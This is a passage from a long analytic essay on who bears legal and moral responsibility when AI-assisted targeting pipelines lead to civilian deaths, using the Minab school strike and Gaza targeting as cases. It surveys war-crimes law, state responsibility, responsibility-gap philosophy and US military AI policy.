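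"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A gunship crew that has just come under fire can check less than a team preparing a strike on a fixed building weeks ahead. Just Security argues that the standard requires at least reasonably current data. Relying on years-old intelligence is hard to reconcile with that standard when the target is a fixed site and public satellite images show that it has changed.

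An army that decides to hit 1,000 targets in a day makes careful checking less practicable. The better reading of the law is that this pace also needs a military reason, because otherwise commanders could weaken their own duty to check by speeding up. Surprise may well be such a reason, since an enemy will move its missiles and commanders after the first bombs fall. But surprise does little to explain why a strike on a fixed building with an old record could not wait until someone had looked at a recent image.

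The Protocol sets no percentage for doubt. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant. With the weak reviewer in the worked example, only 51.9% of the people on the final list are combatants. A commander who knew that could hardly claim a reasonable belief about any single name without further evidence. The 90% that officers reported for Lavender is a harder case, but the duty to verify applies before anyone weighs the remaining doubt. A good average does not excuse the army from spending longer on each file if an analyst could have removed many of the errors that way.

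Under the proportionality rule, a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths can lawfully cap an officer's authority. But it can't replace the commander's comparison of civilian harm and military advantage for each attack, because killing one suspect may bring much less advantage than killing another. Earlier errors also affect this comparison. If planners mistake a school for an empty naval building, they will expect no civilian deaths, and almost any attack on it will look proportionate.

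Once an attack begins, anyone able to stop it must do so if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Just Security raises this duty in connection with the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. Early reports said three missiles hit the compound, while later reports said two hit the school and its grounds. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents. An investigator would need to know whether anyone looked at the result of that impact and could still have diverted the next missile.

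### The reasonable commander and the hidden doubt

Courts judge a commander on the information available when he decided. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges asked only whether he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary given what he knew. This rule is fair to commanders, who must act before they can be certain. But it could also protect an army whose software filters out inconvenient facts before they reach the person who decides.

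Later formulations are more demanding. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that commanders decide based on their assessment of information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to them. The judges in Galić assessed proportionality from the standpoint of a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the available information. An analyst's note in the army's own files is arguably available even if the commander never saw it, especially if one search would have found it.

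The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closest precedent. In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended that she not investigate it. The committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. This reasoning comes close to excusing commanders who rely on wrong information from a targeting pipeline.

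Yet the same report held that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about targets. It added that a few failures don't make a system inadequate if it works in a very high percentage of cases. So a commander who relies on a pipeline needs some evidence of how often it works, which an army doesn't have if it doesn't check whom it has hit.

Suppose an analyst recorded that the shed now belonged to an irrigation company, but the note stayed in a program that the targeting staff did not use. If the commander's staff had tested the software and found that such notes normally reached the target file, he probably acted reasonably in relying on a file that contained no warning. If he knew that the software often lost these notes, he should have asked for a search, and he probably breached the duty to verify by approving the strike without one. If the file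 did contain a warning and he dismissed it, he cannot use the software as an excuse.

There is more dispute over whether building such a pipeline is itself a breach. The verification rule concerns attacks, and a database manager who neglects a record in peacetime is not planning one. An army also could not meet a duty to keep perfect records on every building in a possible enemy country. But the duty of constant care covers military operations in general, and "everything feasible" would mean little if an army could limit what its commanders know by leaving its databases unconnected. The stronger view is that the breach occurs when an army attacks using a pipeline that it knows, or ought to know, fails to pass on warnings. On that view, the army as a whole is in breach even if the last commander is blameless.

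Both kinds of failure seem to have happened at Minab, where American records still listed the school as part of a naval base. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays CNN's report that one analyst had noticed the change at the site, but the note was in a separate tool and never reached the official database. It also reports that the targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated and senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" and said it had directly contributed to the strike. If so, the missing note may help excuse the officers who relied on the database, but not the commanders who overrode the warnings.

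### When a mistake becomes a crime

Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that many breaches of the law of war are not war crimes. A failure to verify a target can put the state in breach even if nobody is guilty of a crime, because a conviction also depends on the accused person's state of mind.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30, the default rule, requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge, which includes being aware that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges interpreted that phrase as virtual certainty. This seems to exclude recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. The Yugoslavia tribunal, which had its own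 statute, did convict people of reckless attacks on civilians. The table applies the two approaches to the shed, which in fact holds pipes.

| The commander's state of mind | Rome Statute, as the ICC has interpreted it | Yugoslavia tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the shed is civilian and attacks it | War crime | War crime |
| Knows of a substantial risk that it is civilian and attacks anyway | Probably not a war crime | Can be a war crime |
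| Carelessly but honestly believes that it holds rockets | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

The middle row matters most for targeting pipelines because their output is probabilistic. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) counts serious violations as war crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly. Just Security applies the Rome Statute's standard and concludes that even gross negligence is not enough for a war crime. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that a failure of precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Prosecutors often prove a state of mind this way, since few defendants confess to one. Hindsight can make such evidence look stronger than it is. A change to a building may be obvious to somebody looking for it in a satellite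 image, but that proves little about an officer who never opened the image, unless he avoided opening it because he feared what he would see.

A commander can be virtually certain that a campaign will hit a non-combatant by mistake without being certain that any particular strike will. Suppose he orders 100 strikes, each with an independent 10% chance of hitting a non-combatant. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. Criminal courts normally judge attacks one at a time, so he may never have the required knowledge about any of them. Recklessness fits his position much better than intent does.

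The law treats a mistake about the facts differently from a mistake about the law. An officer who mistakes a rescue worker for a fighter may lack the intent the crime requires. If he knows the man is an unarmed rescue worker but believes anyone on Hamas's payroll is a lawful target, he has misunderstood the law, which is usually no defence. One of the officers in Gaza said the team training Lavender had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. An investigator would want to know which error the team had made.

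### Command responsibility

A military commander can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes even if he gave no unlawful order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, he is liable if he knew or should have known that forces under his effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or report them for prosecution. The crimes must also result from his failure to control those forces properly.

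Military commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about. This is easier to prove than conscious disregard of clear information, which is the standard for civilian superiors. Just Security applies the civilian test, knowledge or conscious disregard, to the commanders at Minab and expresses doubt that they met it.

That lower standard may still not help a prosecutor, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analysts, planners and missile crew all made honest mistakes, the commander had no crime to prevent or report, however badly he ran his headquarters. Spreading a decision among people who each know very little can therefore protect their superior from liability too. If the commander dismissed the warnings himself, he may have been the only person who knew enough to be guilty, and prosecutors would have to base the case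 on his own decision.

### Why prosecutors rarely reach the early stages

A database keeper who fails to update a record usually does not know that anyone will bomb the building it describes. A developer may know that the model makes mistakes, but not which person it will wrongly mark as a target or whether a reviewer will catch the error. Neither directs an attack. A prosecutor could try to charge them with assisting someone else's crime, but under the Rome Statute an ordinary accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" that crime. If the officer who approved the strike was honestly mistaken, there may be no crime that they could have assisted.

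Timing is another obstacle. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and a developer may finish a model years before the war in which an army uses it. The case would be stronger against someone who kept adjusting the model during the war. If he knew that the model was selecting rescue workers and that officers wanted to attack them, a court could hold him liable as it would an analyst who supplied the names by hand.

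Negligence is easier to prosecute under military law. Just Security considers Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code, the most realistic basis for a prosecution over Minab. To prove dereliction of duty under this article, a prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either intentionally or through negligence. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused meant to hit a school. But Article 92 applies to military personnel, so it would not normally cover a civilian who maintains a database or an engineer at a software company. Prosecutors also still have to tie the failure to one person. The federal War Crimes Act does cover civilians, but its offences require intent, and it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

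### The state answers for all its officials

State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty. Under Article 4 of the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the conduct of any state organ is the state's own, whatever the organ's function or rank. Under Article 7, this holds even if officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, a planner at Central Command and a crew that launches a missile all act for the United States, so an outsider does not have to establish which of them made the decisive mistake.

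A private developer is not ordinarily a state organ, so its conduct counts as the state's only in certain cases, such as when the government directs or controls the work. That limit seldom matters for a strike, because the state is responsible for its own officers' decision to rely on the software.

A state is responsible only if it broke a rule. A mistake does not breach the duty to verify targets if the state's forces did everything feasible. Just Security describes the duty of distinction as objective, meaning that the target must actually be military, but says that the United States qualifies it for reasonable beliefs held in good faith. Attacking a school in the reasonable, good-faith belief that it was a military target would therefore breach the rule on the objective view but not on the American one.

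A state can feasibly do much more than one commander can. A commander may have no way to find an analyst's note in another agency's program, but the state employed the analyst, bought both that program and the commander's, and decided whether to connect them. The government therefore has a poor defence if it argues that the doubt in the note was hidden, though this might excuse the commander.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

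On 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, which American records still listed as part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. On 17 September, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

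The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and saw no evidence of military use. According to DT Next's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it also concluded that the building was "the intended point of impact", so the missile had not missed a target on the base. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that American forces relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not verify it adequately. The mission held that failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target was reckless, not merely negligent, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

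The mission applied the 1949 Geneva Conventions and customary law. The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also considered public statements in which American leaders, including the president and the defense secretary, dismissed binding obligations. These statements may help explain why staff had fewer safeguards, but they are weak evidence of what anyone knew about this building.

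"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the report is not binding. The mission said it lacked the Pentagon's full findings and had received no reply from the United States. Voice of America's *Комісія ООН звинувачує США у можливих воєнних злочинах в Ірані* reports that the mission had asked for information and meetings in June. When the report appeared, the White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, called protecting civilians paramount, and referred questions about operations to the Pentagon.

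Neither office addressed the mission's reasoning about recklessness in these replies. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. That may well be true, but it answers only a charge of deliberate attack, because a person can take a reckless risk without wanting the result.

Legal commentators were already divided. In March, Just Security found a failure of precautions but thought a Rome Statute prosecution was unlikely to succeed on the facts then known. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) was more willing to call the attack a war crime, and stressed that the school was one of 13 buildings that planners had selected in advance. The Asser Institute thought the failure was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that intent or conscious acceptance of the risk would be hard to deny. Lawfare suggested that failing to keep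 no-strike lists up to date could itself breach the law, and that sufficiently reckless individuals might be guilty of a crime.

The disagreement continued after the UN fact-finding mission's report. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's war-crimes analysis, although its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

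The choice of crime is one weak point. The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack, a category that includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective. That can describe a missile fired at a building whose function nobody had checked. But planners chose this building and apparently believed it was military, so the strike also looks like an accurate attack on a misidentified target. The mission's wording is close to an entry in the ICRC's 2005 list of customary war crimes. The matching provision in the Protocol, Article 85, is narrower because it requires the attacker to know that the civilian harm will be excessive. A commander who thought the building was military and empty of civilians did not know that.

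The mission also attributed awareness of the risk to "the United States". That is enough to describe a state's failure, but a criminal conviction requires that a particular person had that awareness. If one analyst knew that the site had changed and another officer approved the target, a court cannot combine their knowledge to establish the mental state the crime requires. CNN's account of commanders who dismissed the warnings would, if correct, point to particular people who were aware of the risk. Investigators would still have to establish whether the warnings concerned the school's record in particular, how serious they sounded, and who read them.

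The evidence for a breach of the duty to verify is therefore much stronger than the evidence against any individual. The Pentagon's investigation could change that. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, and that officials described a series of smaller failures with no single catastrophic decision. Such a finding would make individual charges harder to bring, but the United States would be responsible for all the failures.

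It is not clear where anyone could bring a case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court would need Iran's special consent or a referral by the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Prospect notes that the American military has opened a type of formal inquiry that can lead to disciplinary sanctions. Human Rights Watch points out that a state that commits a violation owes reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation.

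The United States has paid in earlier cases without accepting legal liability. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. In 1996 the United States settled and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Iran had based its case partly on a 1955 friendship treaty, which the United States has since ended. The families from Minab cannot sue in that court because it hears only disputes between states, and Iran now has no obvious treaty under which to sue for them.

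## Who should answer when many people shaped the decision: five views

Courts can rarely convict anyone of a war crime for a mistaken strike, and a state that pays compensation may never say whose fault the strike was. That leaves the moral question of who ought to answer for the deaths. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Writers on military AI have given five main answers, which are easier to compare when applied to a single case.

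Suppose the army's database lists a shed as a weapons store. An irrigation company bought the shed two years ago, and an analyst asked for a correction, but the request has sat for 14 months in a queue of 3,000 because the database office lost half its staff. A contractor's classifier gives the shed a score of 0.81. Its developers calibrated the scores on desert bases, and only three in ten farm buildings with similar scores hold weapons. Page 40 of the manual mentions that nobody tested the model on farmland. A general has put the system into use anyway and ordered her staff to approve 60 targets by nightfall. A colonel receives a one-page brief with the building's listed function, the score and the date of the last check, and approves the strike in 90 seconds. The strike kills seven people, though nobody involved lied or wanted to hit civilians.

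### The commander answers for everything

Under military tradition, the colonel is accountable because he gave the order and could have refused. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that armed forces assign responsibility through command, both legally and institutionally, and that rules requiring direct human control of each machine fit poorly with this practice. *Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reports that militaries prefer the same approach for autonomous weapons, and compares it to the rule for long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will miss their target, and he remains responsible for the decision if they kill someone else.

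The best argument for this view is that it encourages checks before the strike. A colonel who expects to answer alone for seven deaths has a strong reason to ask how old the record is. If he expects to share the blame with a dozen people, he may assume that one of them has already asked. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* warns that when designers, data engineers, military controllers and politicians share responsibility, none may take full responsibility for the action, and the arrangement becomes a way to evade blame. The paper is polemical, but this worry would apply to any army.

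Sparrow doubts that the artillery rule applies to autonomous weapons. A gunner's commander chooses the target and knows roughly how widely the shells scatter, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses targets itself. Sparrow concludes that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control", in a passage that Danaher (2017) calls the classic statement of the problem in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. The colonel chose to approve the shed as a target, but he had no control over the correction queue and could hardly have discovered the calibration problem in 90 seconds.

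Defenders can reply that he should not have relied on a system he didn't understand. Devitt's (2022) chapter on blame in human-AI military teams cites Miller's argument that a responsible commander must understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limitations before using it. That is a good reply if the commander chooses his own tools. But *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that senior commanders may decide to deploy such systems with only a generic understanding of them and of the units that will use them. In the example, the general had chosen the software and set the pace before the colonel saw any files.

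The view is more plausible if it holds each commander accountable for their own decisions. Australia's defence policy partly does this, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Every AI-enabled function must have an identifiable Accountable Officer, nobody can transfer accountability to a technology, and officers must document each delegation and handover. A pipeline with several AI functions could then have several such officers, which departs somewhat from the tradition's undivided responsibility.

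### Nobody can fairly answer

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if he knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions determine who meets these conditions. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

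Machines that learn while in use upset this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer designed the learning method properly, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap, where nobody has enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it.

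Sparrow uses the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft whose software deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and they can't predict what it will learn. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Yet Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies that much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible.

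The colonel's software only made a recommendation. Sparrow thinks human approval avoids his problem in the short to medium term, but that a version of it returns when the person relies crucially on a machine's judgement. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. Matthias adds that people can't really supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them.

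The most direct reply comes from Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Sparrow had likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have some autonomy but not enough to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller answer that it is clear who is responsible when such children kill. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, so Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible. More generally, they argue, it is negligent to give a task to anyone, or anything, that lacks the competence for it, and whoever does so is responsible for the result.

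This reply works well against the general, who deployed a classifier on farmland where nobody had tested it. The shed is also an easier case than the lift, because a classifier whose settings stay fixed after training can be tested on farm buildings beforehand. If nobody could predict its mistakes, that was mostly because nobody had run those tests.

Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower kind of gap, in which nobody is to blame. They say that every engineered system has a tolerance level, which is how reliable it ought to be given its value, the cost of making it safer, the harm its failures would do and who would suffer that harm. If a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps away a properly built bridge, nobody is at fault. A single bad reaction can't show whether a drug is reliable enough. If the limit is one hallucination per 1,000 patients, someone has to count reactions across many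 patients to check it.

The same is true of strikes. Suppose an army could justify a system that was wrong about two targets in 100. The strike on the shed might be one of those two errors, or it might be a sign that the system is really wrong about 40. The army can only find out by investigating its strikes, so if it doesn't, it has created part of the gap itself. Simpson and Müller also require the risk to be distributed fairly, which is hard to do here because the people in the shed never agreed to bear any.

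### The last human becomes a crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is mainly about whom people actually blame after an accident. Elish, an anthropologist, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

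One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off the emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early press reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

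Another case is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a crash results from the way pilot and autopilot interact, the rules treat only the pilot as having failed. Targeting software could get the same protection. If its specification says it only advises and a human decides, it meets that specification even when the human accepts bad advice.

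One objection is that these people did make mistakes, and that if faults in the system excuse the last person, they also excuse every careless approver. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to Devitt, the software kept changing its classification of her, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one the year before. But the safety driver was on her phone, and she could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road.

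Elish accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but objects that the public's attention stopped with them. She limits her idea to perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability, and she accepts that some systems have no crumple zone. For example, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about the overdoses.

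The military cases only partly fit the idea. Devitt cites the punishments after the Kunduz hospital strike as an example, but those punished included a general, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the mistaken strike in Kabul. Armed forces may protect their operators better than Uber protected its driver. If so, the greater danger is that an inquiry will clear the colonel and look no further, rather than that he will take all the blame.

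Elish's cases suggest that the fairness of blaming the last person depends on whether that person had what they needed to make the decision. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) define meaningful human control as an arrangement in which people make all the moral decisions and have what they need to make them, such as time and information. Designers who give someone a decision without these things set that person up to be blamed for the designers' own faults.

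People can exercise this control in advance, when they have time to think but know less about the circumstances, or on the day, when they know more but may have to rush. The colonel had little real control over the shed's file in 90 seconds. The general had much more when she chose the software and set the pace, and so did whoever set the threshold at 0.80. Still, the colonel had some control, because the brief gave the date of the last check and he could have read it in a few seconds.

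### Each person answers for a share

The idea of shared responsibility is meant to capture that mixture of excuse and fault. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies two tests to each person. Did the harm depend on what the person did or failed to do? Could the person have done otherwise, or did they act in ignorance or under compulsion? He then goes through the usual excuses and finds most of them weaker than they sound.

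The colonel might say that if he hadn't approved the strike, another officer would have. Thompson answers that if this excuse clears the colonel, it also clears the other officer, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same.

For Thompson, ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The developers might say they had never heard of the shed, but Thompson requires only that they should have known mistakes of this kind were probable, not that they foresaw this one. Page 40 of the manual shows that they knew where to expect such mistakes.

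The colonel might also say that the order for 60 targets left him no choice. Thompson takes such claims to mean that all the options were unpleasant. The colonel couldn't change the deadline, but he could have set the shed aside and reported that he was one target short.

Thompson also advises describing the outcome as precisely as possible. It is very hard to say who is responsible for "the seven deaths", but much easier to say who let corrections pile up for 14 months, who presented 0.81 without a warning beside it, and who approved a target without reading the date. Devitt's conditions help measure each person's share of the blame. A blameworthy person must know the situation, be able to act on it and be free to do so. The clerk in charge of the queue only weakly meets these conditions, since she couldn't process 3,000 requests with half the staff. She would still have to answer for the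 backlog if she had told nobody about it.

Devitt calls people like the colonel "cooked", meaning that they are good soldiers whose working conditions make good decisions unreasonably hard. She proposes finding such conditions before a system goes into service by asking operators at which points in a decision they felt informed, capable, free to use their own judgement, and responsible. If several officers say they stopped feeling responsible once the score appeared, the army learns of the problem before anyone has died. But whether people feel responsible can differ from whether they are, and Devitt acknowledges that this needs more research.

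Other writers think armies already work this way. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) cites Ekelhof's finding that human agency is typically split across the targeting cycle even without autonomous weapons. The paper suggests writing down what each role answers for, in line with the person's actual ability and authority. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

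One person's blame doesn't have to shrink because others are also to blame. If two guards both fall asleep on duty, neither is half as negligent because the other slept too. Likewise, the colonel's failure to read the date is just as careless whether or not the developers also made a mistake. The involvement of others limits what he answers for without making his own part less serious. Supporters of sole command will object that a shared duty is a weak one, but this assumes that blame is a fixed quantity divided among everyone involved.

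Thompson himself raises a harder problem. Even after an investigator has blamed everyone as much as is fair, the harm may be far greater than all their faults together. Seven people died in this case, but an unread date, a missing warning and a neglected queue are ordinary failings.

### The organisation answers as a body

People who would hold the organisation responsible assign this remainder to the army or the state. Devitt draws on Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from systemic collateral damage, which results from an army's rules, procedures and training. (She also has a category for civilian deaths that commanders foresee and accept as a military necessity.) Crawford argues that armies tend to mistake systemic harm for accidents or blame it on a few bad soldiers, and that military organisations should count as moral agents in their own right. Her account fits the shed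 well, because with that backlog, classifier and deadline, the army would sooner or later have bombed the wrong building whoever was on duty.

Some philosophers object that an organisation can't be a moral agent because it can't feel guilt or shame. Thompson thinks this matters little. People can condemn an organisation, fine it and make it pay compensation even if it isn't a moral agent, and it usually has more power than any individual to compensate victims and change its procedures.

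Thompson rejects holding only the organisation responsible, because then its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for this reason. Its report deliberately assigned no individual blame, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson finds the political calculation understandable but thinks it had serious drawbacks, since a report that ignores what individuals did wrong is a poor guide for later officials.

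Thompson's own solution is to make individuals responsible for the design of the organisation. After a failure, investigators separate personal errors from structural defects, and the organisation names specific people to monitor and correct the structure. If the same defect causes another disaster, everyone knows who must answer for it. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but Thompson admits that the two can conflict, because the people who know an organisation best often have friends in it. In the army example, one officer would be in charge of the correction queue and responsible for making sure that pending corrections reached the target files.

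### Where the views part

| View | Who answers for the shed | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Sole command | The colonel | All seven deaths |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody, if no one could predict or control the error | Nothing, though Sparrow would condemn using such a system |
| Moral crumple zone | The colonel in public; an inquiry should also look at the general, the developers and the database office | His approval, and the conditions they created for it |
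| Shared responsibility | The general, the developers, the colonel and perhaps the clerk | The part that each controlled and could foresee |
| Organisational responsibility | The army and the state | Compensation, and repair of the pipeline |

Some of these views are compatible. Elish's view is mostly about how people assign blame, so someone who accepts it can still think blame should follow each person's contribution. The state can also pay the families while a disciplinary board deals with the colonel.

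They disagree more deeply about foresight. Matthias excuses makers and users who could not have predicted what the machine would do. Under sole command, the colonel is accountable because he accepted a risk, even if he had no idea where it came from. Thompson asks whether a competent person would have expected this kind of mistake. His standard is the most convincing because it removes an incentive to test less. If people answered only for errors they could have predicted, an army that tested its software less would foresee less and so have a better excuse, whereas Thompson would ask why it had not tested more.

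Whether sharing blame makes people less careful is partly a question of fact, and none of these writers measured it among targeting staff. Sole command would probably make the colonel more careful, but he had 60 targets to approve and could not repair the database or recalibrate the model. The people who could have done so would have had nothing to fear. An army could keep much of the benefit by naming one officer who must explain the whole strike, without treating that officer as the only person at fault.

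Organisational liability may also do little to deter individuals. If the treasury pays the families, the general loses nothing, and she may have moved to another post by the time the money arrives. Thompson notes that a penalty on an organisation falls on its individual members anyway, but they may not be the ones who caused the harm. Compensation is still worth paying for the victims' sake, but it would change a general's behaviour only if her superiors also asked who had ordered 60 approvals by nightfall and considered the answer when deciding her next command.

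## Rules and proposals, tested against the documented failures

The army's rules determine whether anyone asks the general about her deadline. Governments wrote most current rules on military AI with autonomous weapons in mind. But people approved the strikes in Gaza and Minab, so a rule that only requires a human in the chain would not have stopped any of them.

### What American policy covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, introduced in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to pass reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sorts systems by how much they do without an operator. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that updating these definitions would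 be enough.

The directive does not cover programs that only recommend targets, because they don't fire anything. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute this gap to a belief that such software leaves human judgement intact. They argue that this belief is mistaken because the software narrows the options before a human sees them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

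In 2026 Pentagon policy shifted further towards speed. In the AI strategy he issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the strategy as a sign that the department would also reconsider its earlier restraints. On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by late November.

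The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations. He was worried about American troops, but the same faulty recommendation could kill civilians. The memorandum makes commanders accountable, but Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes this as a duty to keep up with rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties, which would not help a family in Minab.

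The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg's reporters read the document, and NDTV carried their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present a human starts each action, but the new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any.

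This doctrine applies to decision support because it covers targeting as a whole. But an investigator can't check whether somebody followed a general warning against over-reliance, whereas they could check whether somebody spent a required minimum time on each file. A Pentagon official repeated to Bloomberg the assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Even good rules need people to apply them. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Trump's second administration has since sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine for this work, but that Congress must change the law first. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the operational testing office by two-thirds.

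### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could close part of the gap through the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would cover target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change".

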